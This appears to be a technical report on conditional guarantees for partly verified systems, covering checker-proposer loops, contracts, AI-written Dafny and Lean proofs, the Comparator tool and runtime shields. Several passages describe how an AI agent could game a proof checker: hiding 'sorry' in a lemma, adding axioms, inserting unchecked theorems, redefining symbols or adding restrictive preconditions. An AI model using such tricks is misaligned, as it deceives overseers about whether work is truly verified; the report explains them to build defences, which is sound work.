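# Conditional correctness guarantees for systems that are only partly formally verified

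## What a partly verified system can promise

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, circuit or controller meets a precise written description of what it should do. Such a proof covers every possible run, including cases nobody thought to test. It has also taken a lot of work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C code, and proving them correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Most large systems with any proof at all therefore have one for only some of their parts, so any promise that the whole system has some property is conditional on a number of other things being true.

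In many newer systems, the part without a proof is a learned component, such as a neural network or a language model, and a formal component checks its output. The learned component, called the proposer, produces a program, a proof or a robot arm movement, for example, and the formal component, called the checker, accepts or rejects it. Suppose a company with electric delivery vans uses a learned planner as the proposer to choose a route for each van. The checker is a short program that adds up the lengths of the roads on the map and accepts the route only if the total is no more than 200 km, the range of the battery. This 200 km rule is the specification, the formal statement of the property that the checker tests or proves. If the checker rejects a route, the van uses a fallback, which is a safe action such as staying at the depot.

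The company can promise its drivers a working battery all the way only if the roads are open and the battery lasts 200 km. These are assumptions, meaning conditions that the promise depends on and that could turn out to be false. A conditional guarantee is a promise that a property holds whenever the listed assumptions hold.

### An untrusted proposer behind a sound checker

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, survey more than a decade of work on programs that return, with each answer, evidence that a much simpler program can check. Namjoshi and Zuck (2025), in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, use sorting as their first example. A sorting program takes a list *a* and returns a list *b*, which is correct if it is in order and contains exactly the elements of *a*. A checker can confirm the order in one pass through *b*. Checking that the elements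 match is about as hard as sorting, unless the program also returns a list of positions showing where in *a* each element of *b* came from. With that list, the checker needs only one more pass. It marks each position as it reaches it, and rejects the answer if a position is out of range, is already marked, or holds a different element from the one in *b*. Namjoshi and Zuck report a formal proof that this checker is correct, and it works for any sorting program that returns such a list.

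Their general definition shows why the quality of the proposer drops out. Let ψ be the set of pairs (x, y) in which y is a correct output for the input x. Let V be the checker, which reads x, y and a piece of evidence w and returns true or false. V is sound if, for every x, y and w,

V(x, y, w) = true ⇒ (x, y) ∈ ψ.

A sound checker never accepts anything that violates the specification, whichever program produced it. With a worse program, the checker will accept less often, but whatever it accepts will still satisfy the specification. Kleppmann likewise argues that it doesn't matter if language models write nonsense proofs, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2025) argues for machine learning systems that return a checkable certificate with each result.

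*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for verifying vehicles and robots that contain learned parts. People took significant time to write the proofs for one case study by hand, while the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote those for another of similar complexity in a few minutes. Lean, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, checked both sets in the same way, so accepting the proofs did not require trusting Claude Code.

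In that case study, ScenicProver generated the theorem statements itself. This matters because a proposer that can choose the statement as well as the proof can prove something easy and irrelevant, and the checker will correctly accept it. The argument also requires a sound checker. If the checker has a hole, a proposer that keeps trying until something passes has a fairly good chance of finding it.

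Checking individual runs can take much less work than a full proof. Namjoshi and Zuck compare the two approaches for a 1,000-line compiler transformation. A full proof took about 10,000 lines and more than a person-year of expert effort, while making the transformation produce evidence for a checker took 200 extra lines and three person-weeks. But the full proof covers all runs in advance, whereas the checker covers only the runs it has checked, one at a time. Bad runs can still happen, and when the checker rejects one, the system needs a fallback.

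Soundness alone is also easy to achieve. As Namjoshi and Zuck note, a V that returns false on everything is sound, since it never accepts a wrong answer. In the van company, it would keep every van at the depot, so no battery would run flat but no parcels would be delivered. Such a V lacks completeness, which means that for every correct pair (x, y) there is some w that V accepts. McConnell and colleagues give an example that shows how the two properties differ. Suppose a program reports that nobody can colour the points of a certain network red and green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. As evidence it returns a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Soundness requires only that an odd loop makes the colouring impossible, which is easy to see. Completeness requires the converse, that every uncolourable network contains an odd loop, which is also true, but the person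 relying on the answer doesn't need to know it.

Rice's theorem rules out an automatic method that is both sound and complete for most interesting questions about what programs do. Real checkers therefore reject some good proposals, and a guarantee is hard to judge without knowing how many. The fallback after a rejection also matters. Rejecting every steering command is safe for a van parked at the depot, but not for one moving at motorway speed unless something else can steer. A shield, which checks each proposed action at run time and replaces the unsafe ones, is only as good as the actions it substitutes.

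### What the guarantee rests on without proof

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but has no proof of its own. It includes the compiler, the runtime, the hardware and the interface code, which is the unverified code that connects verified code to the network, files, sensors or users. Proof assistants shrink the base by having one small program, the kernel, check every proof step, but they can't eliminate it. Namjoshi and Zuck find it hard to conceive of a core that is fully trustworthy and can do all the checking, and they point out that the automatic solvers many checkers rely on have bugs. Two or three unrelated checkers can examine the same piece of evidence, though, because the evidence depends only on the specification.

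*Explicit Assumptions*, by Kanig, Chapman and colleagues, describes a mission-critical industrial application under the cover name Project X. One of its programs had 61,000 lines in SPARK, a language with tools for formal proof, and 26,000 lines in C, which those tools could not analyse. The analysis of the SPARK code assumed, for instance, that every procedure sets its output values before returning. The tools confirmed this for SPARK procedures, but a human reviewer had to check the C functions against a checklist. The project listed ten such assumptions at the border between the two languages and gave each one its own kind of evidence: automatic code generation, automated analysis, review or testing. Testing was the only evidence for the assumption that the C code had no run-time errors. Kanig and colleagues judge that the approach proved reliable, but admit that 26,000 lines of C feels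 "a little too large for comfort".

### From the model to the world

Every proof is about a model, so applying one to vans on real roads takes a further step. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025), a survey of the assumptions behind guarantees for software-controlled physical systems, gives a formula for that step. The formula has seven symbols, and each can be explained using the vans as an example.

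- w is the real system: this van, with this battery.
- e is the environment that the system meets in operation: today's roads, traffic and weather.
- m is the model that the designers reason about: a network of roads with fixed lengths, and an ideal van that covers exactly 200 km on a charge.
- x is the data from design time: the map file.
- Ĝ, the abstract guarantee, is a statement about m and x only. In the map file, the accepted route is no longer than 200 km.
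- G, the operational guarantee, is a statement about w and e that observation could refute. The van arrives before its battery is flat.
- A, the assumption, is a statement about the whole configuration u = (w, e, m, x). The roads on the route are open and as long as the map file has them, and the battery lasts at least 200 km today.

With ⊨ for "satisfies", the formula is

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G).

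If the model and its design-time data satisfy the abstract guarantee, and the assumptions correctly link them to the real system and its surroundings, then the real system satisfies the operational guarantee. Proof tools can establish Ĝ, but no proof tool can establish A by reasoning about m, because A is partly about the van and the road. Checking that part requires measurement, inspection or monitoring.

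Li and colleagues illustrate A with a condition common in machine learning, "no distribution shift", which means that observations during operation follow the same statistical distribution as the data used to build and calibrate the model. This condition involves all four of w, e, m and x. Statistical tests can detect when it fails, and after that the confidence levels computed from the old data mean little.

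They also require that an assumption be satisfiable and falsifiable. An assumption that nothing could satisfy would make the formula true of any system. One that nothing could refute gives the reader no information, so their survey left out phrases like "the environment behaves reasonably". The requirement still allows circular assumptions. For example, "The van will not run out of charge" is both satisfiable and falsifiable, but using it as A assumes the conclusion.

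If A is false, the formula guarantees nothing, but the system may still work correctly. If a diversion makes a 180 km trip 190 km long, the assumption about the roads is false, but the van still arrives. The same can happen with verified software. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), an article in the programming newsletter Computer Things, points out that people often add an assumption just to make a proof easier. Its example is a function that pads text to a given width. Proving that the result lines up on screen is far easier for plain ASCII characters than for all of Unicode, so a proof may assume ASCII even if the code handles every script correctly. Li and colleagues at one point call an assumption a necessary condition for the guarantee, which is a little strong, because the outcome may be correct even when an assumption the proof needs is false.

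The formula is useful after an accident. If the operational guarantee failed even though the abstract one held, at least one assumption was false, and investigators can check the listed assumptions one by one.

### Contracts and how they fit together

Most systems have several components, each with its own assumptions. The usual approach is to give each component a contract, which pairs an assumption with a guarantee. A component satisfies its contract in a given run if the assumption implies the guarantee in that run, so the contract allows any behavior if the assumption fails.

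Vin and colleagues use three contracts to analyze an automatic emergency brake. The perception system measures the distance to the car ahead to within a stated error. The control system orders full braking whenever the measured distance is below a danger threshold. When ordered to, the brakes slow the car by a stated amount. Each component's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumption. Given a proof that the three contracts suffice, the car keeps its distance as long as they all hold. A bound like the one on perception is called a perception contract if it is enough to prove the whole system safe.

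Each component's guarantee must satisfy the assumptions of the components that rely on it. Suppose the car must brake whenever the true distance is 10 m or less, and perception is accurate to 2 m. A car 10 m away may then measure as 12 m, so the control rule has to trigger at a measured distance of 12 m. If the sensor is replaced with one accurate only to 5 m, the same car may measure as 15 m. The controller then satisfies its contract without braking, and the guarantee for the whole system no longer holds. A replacement component is safe if its contract refines the old one, meaning that it assumes no more and, wherever the old assumption holds, guarantees at least as much. Vin and colleagues specify that where the evidence comes from testing, their result holds for the simulated car and does not close the gap between simulation and road.

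*Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003) sets out the simplest rule of composition. If component M₁ has property P whenever its surroundings satisfy an assumption A, and component M₂ satisfies A unconditionally, then M₁ and M₂ together have P. The hard part is finding an A strong enough to guarantee P for M₁ but weak enough for M₂ to satisfy. The paper automates this search with a program that proposes an A, strengthens it when the first condition fails, and, when the second fails, determines whether the system really violates P or A was too strong. Cobleigh and colleagues applied the method to control software for an experimental Mars rover at NASA.

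In that rule the reasoning runs one way, from M₂ to M₁. Often each component relies on the other, and then it can go wrong. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, show the danger with two tiny processes. The variables c and d both start at 0. One process keeps copying d into c, and the other keeps copying c into d. Consider this pair of contracts: c is always 0 provided that d is always 0, and d is always 0 provided that c is always 0. Both processes keep their contracts, and together they do hold both variables at 0. Now change the property. Let c eventually equal 1 provided that d eventually does, and the other way round. The same two processes keep these contracts too. Yet both variables stay at 0 for ever, and neither promise comes true. (A depot that loads a van once the dispatcher has released it, and a dispatcher who releases the van once the depot has loaded it,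 are in the same position.)

"Always 0" can fail only at a particular instant, when some process writes another value. The first process to do so would break its guarantee while its assumption still held, violating its contract. "Eventually 1" fails only if 1 is never written, so there is no instant at which it fails and no process that fails first. Properties that can fail only at a particular instant are called safety properties, and the circular argument works for them under some further conditions.

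One of those conditions is about timing. If "assumption implies guarantee" is judged over a whole run, a component can break its guarantee early and still meet its specification if its environment breaks the assumption later. Abadi and Lamport therefore require the guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption. This turns the circular argument into an ordinary induction. Both guarantees hold at the start. If both have held up to some step, then so have both assumptions, because each component's assumption is the other's guarantee, and both guarantees must therefore hold for one more step.

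In a large project the problem is also one of bookkeeping. Kanig and colleagues propose that every verification activity, whether proof or test, should put out its results in the form

A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → C.

They call C a claim because it isn't guaranteed until somebody verifies the assumptions. With all such statements in one place, a program can list the unverified assumptions behind a claim, or the claims that lose their support if an assumption turns out to be false. If the program works forward only from established facts, it will never accept two claims that rest only on each other. It will also reject the circular reasoning for "always 0", which is sound but then needs a separate argument.

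### The van and the closed road

The planner proposes a route that measures 180 km on the map. The checker accepts it because the van has a range of 200 km. A road closure then forces a diversion that makes the trip 230 km, and the van stops 30 km short of its destination.

The checker worked correctly, and the abstract guarantee held because the route in the map file was shorter than 200 km. However, the company's promise about the actual trip depended on the assumption that the roads on the route were open. That assumption was false, so the company had promised nothing about that trip. The failure came from the input map, which did not match the actual roads.

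The company could weaken the assumption from "no diversions" to "diversions add at most d km" and accept a route only if its length plus d is no more than 200 km. With d = 20, the checker still accepts the 180 km route, and a 50 km diversion still strands the van. With d = 50, it rejects every route over 150 km, so this customer never gets a parcel, even when the road is open. Alternatively, the van could run the check again when it meets the closure. If it has driven 60 km by then, it has 140 km of range left and 170 km to go with the diversion, so the checker rejects the rest of the route and the van drives the 60 km home. Namjoshi and Zuck recommend the same order for components in general, checking the assumption before certifying the guarantee. They add that when the assumption fails, the certificate may only be able to signal the failure. That signal is useful here because the van can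 still get home.

The specification can fail even when all the roads are open. Suppose the 200 km rule covers only the way out, but the van also has to come back without charging. The map and the checker are both right, and the van reaches the customer as the operational guarantee promised. But the round trip is 360 km, and the specification left out the property the company cared about, which was that the van could get there and back on one charge.

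Suppose the map shows the closure and the proposed route is correctly measured at 230 km, but the checker mistakenly converts the length to miles and compares 143 with the limit of 200. The checker then accepts a route that breaks the rule as written, so it is unsound, and no improvement to the map or the rule will help. If the mistake is instead in the program that feeds lengths to the checker, the fault is in interface code, but the result is the same.

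| What failed | Length on the map | Distance needed | Rule as written | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 180 km | 230 km | Met | Better map data, a margin, or a second check on the road |
| Specification | 180 km | 360 km | Met | A rule for the round trip |
| Checker | 230 km | 230 km | Broken | A correct checker |

In all three cases, the checker accepted the route and the battery still went flat. To tell the cases apart, an investigator can first redo the sum by hand from the stored map. If the route breaks the rule, the checker is at fault. If it doesn't, the investigator can compare the map with the road. If those match and the battery performed as stated, the rule is the only remaining explanation.

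The cases are less distinct than the table makes them look. The closed road could also count as a bad specification, since the rule was about length on the map and the company meant distance driven. Computer Things describes the same ambiguity in a well-known bug in binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list. People had proved the method correct for numbers of any size, but computers store numbers of limited size, and a large enough sum overflows. The bug can be called a wrong property or a false assumption that sums never overflow. For whoever repairs the system, the label matters less than finding the document, data source or program that has to change.

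The planner is not at fault in any of the three cases, but it can still make things worse. A planner that searches thousands of routes for the shortest one on the map will tend to pick routes whose length the map understates. The checker uses the same map, so it accepts them. The conditional guarantee remains true, but its assumption is false more often for these routes than for randomly chosen ones.

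## Checking a proposed program or proof before it is used

A program or proof, unlike a van's route, needs checking only once, before it is used. Rejecting one at this stage also does little harm, because nothing is waiting on the result and the fallback is to try again.

### The loop

A language model receives a specification and writes a program, a proof or both. A checker then accepts the result or returns an error message. If there is an error, the model uses the message to revise its work and resubmits it, until the checker accepts it or the budget runs out.

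Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, built such a loop for Dafny, a programming language whose programs include their own specifications. In each round the model receives the file to complete, its last attempt with the error messages, and a page of notes on all the earlier attempts, and it returns a whole file. One script checks that every clause of the original specification is still there, and another searches for commands such as `assume`, which make Dafny accept a fact without proof. Dafny then runs and lists the conditions it could not prove, with their line numbers and sometimes with concrete values that violate them. Finally, another language model looks for cheats that the scripts would miss, such as a definition rewritten so that it is true of everything.

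The scripts need as much care as the proof tool. A script that only checks that the original clauses are still present would accept a file with an added clause. If the model adds the precondition "n is 0" to a program that should work for every n, the file passes, but the guarantee covers only one input. Breen and colleagues prevent this with a scoring rule that requires an unmodified specification. The final check, by a language model, can only reject, so it can't approve anything Dafny has rejected. But for any cheat that only this check would catch, the guarantee depends on a language model's judgement.

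With up to 20 attempts per problem, the loop produced verified programs for 56.4% of 250 programming-competition problems, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. On an older benchmark, which supplies the program and asks only for the missing proof annotations, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 68.5% in one attempt to 92.7% in the loop, with most of the gain in the first five rounds. Some of this improvement probably comes from the extra attempts alone, and the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the error messages. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, kept the base model fixed and changed how the system used the checker's messages. On a small set of Lean tasks, plain repair solved 46.2%, while splitting each proof into smaller goals and revising them one at a time solved 69.2%.

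Agents now run loops like this on large programs. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents ported a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks.

### How a kernel checks a proof

The checker is usually either the kernel of a proof assistant such as Lean or a program verifier such as Dafny. A program verifier works out what must be true for the program to be correct, then passes those conditions to an automatic solver to check.

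ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a blog post about writing a decompressor in Lean, contains a proof short enough to follow in full. The decompressor handles files in blocks. One type of block stands for a single byte repeated many times. To decode it, the program must read the first byte of the block's contents. If the contents were empty, the same code in C would have undefined behaviour, so anything could happen. Lean lets the programmer prove that the contents aren't empty, as follows.

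1. The program asked for as many bytes as the block's header gives as its content size, and the reading function returns exactly the number requested. So the number of bytes equals the content size.
2. In this branch of the program, the block is of the repeated-byte type.
3. An earlier theorem establishes that every block of this type has a content size of 1.
4. From 2 and 3, the content size is 1.
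5. From 1 and 4, the number of bytes is 1, so there is a first byte.

At step 4 the kernel confirms that the theorem in step 3 applies to blocks of this type, that step 2 supplies such a block, and that the conclusion has exactly the form that step 5 needs. This takes no search or insight. Finding the steps is harder, and can be done by language models or by Lean programs called tactics. If a bug in a tactic produces a bad step, the kernel will reject it. If a step is missing, Lean reports the remaining goal and the facts available for proving it, which the model can use in its next attempt.

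Nobody has to read an accepted proof, but ImperialViolet notes that its contents can still matter, because people may have to repair it when the program changes and a badly built proof can use enormous amounts of memory during checking. The post also describes a harder case, proving four properties of the table that the decompressor uses to turn bits back into symbols. One property is that for every symbol in use and every possible next state, exactly one state for that symbol leads to that next state. Several language models could prove all four in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. They had to rewrite part of the table-building code to do it, which was harmless because the theorem covers the rewritten code.

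### How Dafny checks a loop

A Dafny program states what it requires of its inputs (the precondition) and what it ensures about its result (the postcondition). These are the assumption and guarantee of a contract. Breen and colleagues use a loop that adds up the integers from 0 to n as their example. A version of it looks like this:

```
method SumTo(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
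  ensures total == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  var k := 0;
  total := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant 0 <= k <= n
    invariant total == k * (k + 1) / 2
  {
    k := k + 1;
    total := total + k;
  }
}
```

The two lines marked `invariant` have no effect when the program runs. A loop invariant is a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every iteration. Here, the invariants are that k stays between 0 and n and that the total so far is the sum of the integers up to k. Dafny turns the program and its annotations into logical conditions.

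- **Start.** If n ≥ 0, the invariants hold for k = 0 and total = 0. They do, since 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n and 0 = 0 × 1 / 2.
- **One round.** If the invariants hold and k < n, they still hold after k has grown by 1 and total has grown by the new k. Since k < n and both are integers, k + 1 ≤ n. And k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, which is the same formula with k + 1 in place of k.
- **End.** If the invariants hold and k < n is false, the postcondition holds. Now k ≤ n and k ≥ n, so k = n, and total = n(n + 1)/2.
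- **Stopping.** The difference n − k falls by 1 in each round and never drops below 0, so the loop ends.

For each condition, Dafny uses a solver to check whether any values of n, k and total could make it false. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the condition holds for all values. The check covers every n from 0 upwards without running the loop.

Suppose the model had swapped the two lines inside the loop. With n = 1, k = 0 and total = 0, the program would add 0 to the total and then raise k to 1. The invariant now requires a total of 1, but the total is still 0. Dafny rejects the program, identifies the failed invariant and may report these values. The model can then correct the order and resubmit.

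Dafny also rejects some correct programs. If the invariant 0 ≤ k ≤ n is missing its upper limit, the solver can't rule out the loop ending with n = 3, k = 5 and total = 15. No run reaches those values, but they satisfy all the remaining annotations. In this case, the invariant needs to be strengthened and the code can stay the same. The model has to work out whether the error is in the code or in the annotations.

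The precondition is necessary too. For n = −3 the loop never runs and the total is 0, while the formula gives 3. Dafny checks that every call to `SumTo` from other Dafny code has n ≥ 0. If someone compiles the method to Python and calls it from ordinary Python code, Dafny doesn't check that call, so the precondition becomes an assumption about the interface code.

The two kinds of checker differ in how much their users have to trust. A Lean user relies on a kernel of a few thousand lines, while a Dafny user relies on the translation from program to conditions and on the solver, both large and complicated. Lean's own slides from June 2026 call Dafny's trusted base "vast". In return, Dafny fills in the routine steps automatically, so the proof of the sum formula above consists of two invariants.

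De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, raises two further objections to solvers. He created both Lean and Z3, a widely used solver, so he knows both approaches, but he has an interest in Lean's success. His first objection is that a solver answers only pass or fail, which gives an AI system nothing to learn from. That is too strong for Dafny, which provides line numbers and counterexamples that Breen and colleagues fed back to their model. His second is that proofs often break when the solver changes or when someone rewords a specification without changing its meaning. ImperialViolet makes a similar complaint about F*, another language that relies on a solver: it is easy to write something that keeps the solver running for hours, and regular users develop an intuition for what will work.

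The choice may matter less in future. Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier built inside Lean, ran faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks in preliminary results from the Lean slides.

### A theorem about a compression program

lean-zip is a compression program that AI agents wrote in Lean, together with proofs about it. De Moura describes the work. Claude, a general-purpose model with no special training in proofs, rewrote the C library zlib in Lean. It ran the result against the library's existing tests, then stated and proved theorems about it. According to a talk summary from the conference AI Engineer, this took about a week and 32,000 lines of proof. The main theorem takes up only a few lines, and each piece of it has a plain meaning.

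- `(data : ByteArray)`: for every sequence of bytes, which can be the contents of any file,
- `(level : UInt8)`: and for every compression level from 0 to 255 (zlib's users normally choose one from 0 to 9),
- `(hsize : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024)`: provided that the data has fewer than 1,073,741,824 bytes, or about 1 GB,
- `ZlibEncode.compress data level`: if lean-zip's compressor compresses the data at that level
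- `ZlibDecode.decompressSingle`: and lean-zip's decompressor then decompresses the result,
- `= .ok data`: the decompressor reports success and returns exactly the original data.

The size limit is the only explicit assumption, and it is easy to miss. As AI Engineer notes in its summary, the plain-language requirement, that decompressing compressed data returns the original, contains no such limit. The limit doesn't come from the file format either. De Moura explains that the AI's proof used "fuel", a counter that limits how many steps a function may take, and that the AI picked a size for which the fuel was sure to be enough. A human engineer would probably have removed the limit. The theorem doesn't cover a 2 GB file, though the program may well work on one.

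In the newer version in the Lean slides from June 2026, the decompressor takes a maximum output size as an extra input, and the theorem assumes only that the data is no larger than this maximum. The guarantee therefore covers a 2 GB file if the user sets the maximum to 2 GB.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem alone doesn't establish that lean-zip compresses anything. A program whose compressor and decompressor both return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The original data would come back at every compression level, but no file would get smaller.

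The theorem also doesn't establish that lean-zip can read files made by other programs, because it covers only data that lean-zip's own compressor has produced. Suppose the compressor and the decompressor both had the same two entries of a code table swapped. The errors would cancel out and the theorem would still hold, but lean-zip couldn't exchange files with any other program. To rule this out, someone would have to write a formal description of the file format and prove that the decompressor correctly decodes every file that fits it. De Moura's evidence on this point is that lean-zip passed zlib's tests. He takes this as confirming that the two programs behave alike, but tests can confirm it only for the files they include.

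The theorem doesn't cover damaged or malicious files for the same reason, and for many users these are the main worry. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports a project that chose a different property to prove, for existing C code from liblzma, another compression library. Over 1,595 sessions, agents constructed the proofs while humans kept control of the specifications. The resulting 22 theorems establish, under stated preconditions, that the decoder components never misuse memory, and that if they finish, their results agree with a model of what they should compute. This is closer to what someone who opens files from strangers needs, though lean-zip's round-trip guarantee is more useful for someone backing up their own files.

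The theorem also sets no limit on running time or memory use, so a decompressor that took a year over each file would satisfy it. Breen and colleagues compiled the 127 of their programs that Dafny had accepted for easy and medium competition problems, and ran them on the competition's tests. Only 38 passed, while 83 ran out of time, 6 ran out of memory, and none failed by giving a wrong answer. Some of the slowness came from the translation into Python, but the specifications also set no time limits, so the agents were free to choose slow methods that were easy to prove correct. ImperialViolet's decompressor, whose author calls it a toy, is 10 times slower than the standard tool.

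Finally, the theorem covers only two functions. lean-zip also opens ZIP archives, and the code that reads them has no theorems. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, reports one bug in that code and another in Lean's runtime, both outside the scope of the proofs.

### From tick marks to the list of axioms

People checking a proof see a message on a screen, not the kernel's acceptance itself, which this report has so far treated as proof that the theorem holds. A file can produce the right message without containing the right proof. *AXLE* (2026), which presents a cloud service for checking Lean proofs, explains that Lean lets a file define new notation, tactics and axioms, and run its own programs during checking. These features are useful, but each can let a file compile without proving the intended statement.

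The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks. It distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. This rule is sensible when a model repeatedly attempts a proof, even if there is no intent to deceive.

Suppose an agent has to prove the sum formula in Lean. The simplest check is to look for the two blue tick marks that the editor shows beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The ticks don't appear if the agent leaves a gap in the proof with the placeholder `sorry`.

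But the agent could put the `sorry` in a smaller theorem and use that theorem to prove the formula. The formula then gets its ticks because its own proof is complete. The command `#print axioms` reveals the gap by listing everything that the theorem and its dependencies assume without proof. The names `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` are harmless because they belong to Lean's standard logic. The name `sorryAx` means that a proof somewhere is incomplete. A name containing `_native` means that Lean ran compiled code for a calculation and accepted the result without proof, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. Any other name is an axiom that someone has added, and it could be the sum formula itself.

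A more determined agent could write a small program that inserts the theorem directly into Lean's list of proved results without having the kernel check it. The list of axioms may then show no problem. lean4checker catches this by running the stored proofs through the kernel.

None of these checks helps if the agent has changed the meaning of the statement. If it has redefined the plus sign, for example, the theorem could look right but be trivial. A related problem arises when the agent has to write the statement itself. For *Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* (2026), a paper on permutations, an AI system called AxiomProver received three theorems in a text file. It produced one Lean file with the formal statements and another with the proofs. Lean can check the proofs against the statements, but a person still has to compare the statements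 with the text file.

### Comparator

Comparator is a tool that checks a proof against a statement the proposer doesn't control. The person who wants the proof writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and a configuration file, which names the theorem and the permitted axioms. The proposer submits a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. For example, in Reservoir's *lean eval*, a set of benchmark problems on Lean's package site, the solver may write in `Submission.lean` and a folder of helper files, but must not edit the challenge, the configuration or a fixed file that connects the submission to the challenge.

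Comparator is now a command in Lake, Lean's build tool, which the Lean Language Reference's *Lake* documents. It works in this order.

1. It builds the solution inside a sandbox. Building a Lean file can run any program the file contains, so the sandbox hides the user's home directory, blocks the network and allows writing only in one project folder.
2. It exports the challenge and the solution to a plain data format. The remaining steps use the exported data, because loading the solution's compiled files directly would give an attacker another way in.
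3. It compares the theorem in the two exports, including every definition that the theorem depends on, however indirectly. A redefined plus sign fails here.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and any other kernels that the user has chosen.

If all the steps succeed, Comparator guarantees that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, that the proof uses no axioms beyond the permitted ones, and that Lean's kernel and every other chosen kernel accept it. According to the manual, this guarantee depends on seven assumptions.

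1. Everything that the challenge file imports is trustworthy.
2. So are the project's build settings and the packages they bring in.
3. The build starts clean, with nothing left over from an earlier one. An earlier build of the solution could already have run hostile code and altered the challenge.
4. The sandbox program, bubblewrap, is available. It exists only for Linux.
5. The user running Comparator has no administrator rights.
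6. The kernels don't all share a flaw that makes them accept the same incorrect proof.
7. The solution doesn't exploit unknown weaknesses in other software or hardware on the machine.

Kanig and colleagues recommended stating claims in this form. The claim here covers only two files and a set of kernels, and whoever wrote the challenge is responsible for the meaning of the theorem. Users can check several of the assumptions in a minute, such as the clean build and the lack of administrator rights. The manual's chapter on validating proofs adds two assumptions to these seven, that Lean's logic is consistent and that Comparator's own code is correct.

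Assumption 6 has become weaker, and so easier to satisfy, as the tool has developed. Reservoir's *Comparator*, an earlier description, assumed that Lean's kernel was correct, or that at least one of Lean's kernel and an independent kernel called nanoda was correct. The current command's `--paranoid` option adds five external checkers, all of which must accept the proof. They include nanoda, which independent developers wrote in Rust, and lean4lean, in which Carneiro has proved parts of the kernel correct. Another, con-leche, comes with a machine-checked proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, so it could accept a contradiction only if set theory were inconsistent or con-leche didn't run as written.

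An incorrect proof now has to pass every one of these programs, which is much harder than passing one. But the chance of that can't be found by multiplying the programs' individual chances of error, because the checkers aren't fully independent. They all implement the same logic, and both lean4lean and con-leche are written in Lean and rely on its compiler. The extra kernels have already been useful, since release notes in the Lean Language Reference mention kernel bugs that could affect Comparator unless the user also ran an external checker. More kernels are available in the Lean Kernel Arena, which in November 2026 listed ones written in C++, Rust, Haskell, C# and TeX.

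All this checking takes time, and a loop may produce thousands of candidates. The AXLE service has a faster test that compares the statement and the axioms but doesn't run everything through the kernel again. AXLE's developers accept that a file with an unchecked theorem could pass this test, but report that this rarely happens with AI-generated proofs. It is reasonable to use the fast test inside the loop and Comparator on the final result, since only the final result will be used.

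Comparator works best when the challenge already contains every definition in the theorem. The lean-zip theorem is harder to check because it mentions a compressor and a decompressor that the agent has to write. The person setting the challenge could copy the agent's finished program into the challenge file, but would then have to review it, since Comparator treats that file as trusted. They could instead leave both functions blank for the agent to fill in, but Comparator then checks only that each has the right name and type and uses permitted axioms. A compressor that returns its input unchanged would pass, so Reservoir's description requires a further check, possibly by a human, whenever a solution fills in a definition.

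## Checking proposed actions while a system runs

A rejected command to a moving car, unlike a rejected proof, needs a replacement within a fraction of a second, and that fallback has to work from wherever the car is. Engineers therefore have to design the checker and the fallback together.

### Simplex and shields

Engineers call the usual arrangement Simplex, and *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) cites work from 1998 for it. An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, proposes a command. A monitor checks whether the command and the latest sensor readings satisfy a condition that the designers worked out in advance. If they do, the command goes to the motors and brakes. If not, a simpler controller with a safety proof takes over.

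This works because a command has no physical effect until it reaches the actuators, the parts that move things. As *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) points out, the system can discard a wrong decision before then. This doesn't work for conditions in the environment, such as a patch of ice, which the system can't discard.

The neural network doesn't have to be proved correct, because a sound monitor checks each action it proposes. But the fallback works only from some states. Full braking works 100 m from a wall, but not 5 m from it at motorway speed. So before allowing an action, the monitor has to check that the fallback will still work afterwards.

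Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, trace shields back to Simplex. What a classical shield adds is an algorithm that works out the permitted actions from a model of the system and its surroundings:

1. Start with the set W of all safe states.
2. For each state in W, look for an action that keeps the system in W whatever the environment does. If there is none, remove the state.
3. Repeat step 2 until a whole round removes nothing.
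4. At run time, allow an action only if all its possible results lie in what remains of W.

In symbols, let S be the set of safe states and next(s, a, e) the state that follows s when the system does a and the environment does e. Then W₀ = S, and

Wᵢ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wᵢ : there is an a such that next(s, a, e) ∈ Wᵢ for every e}.

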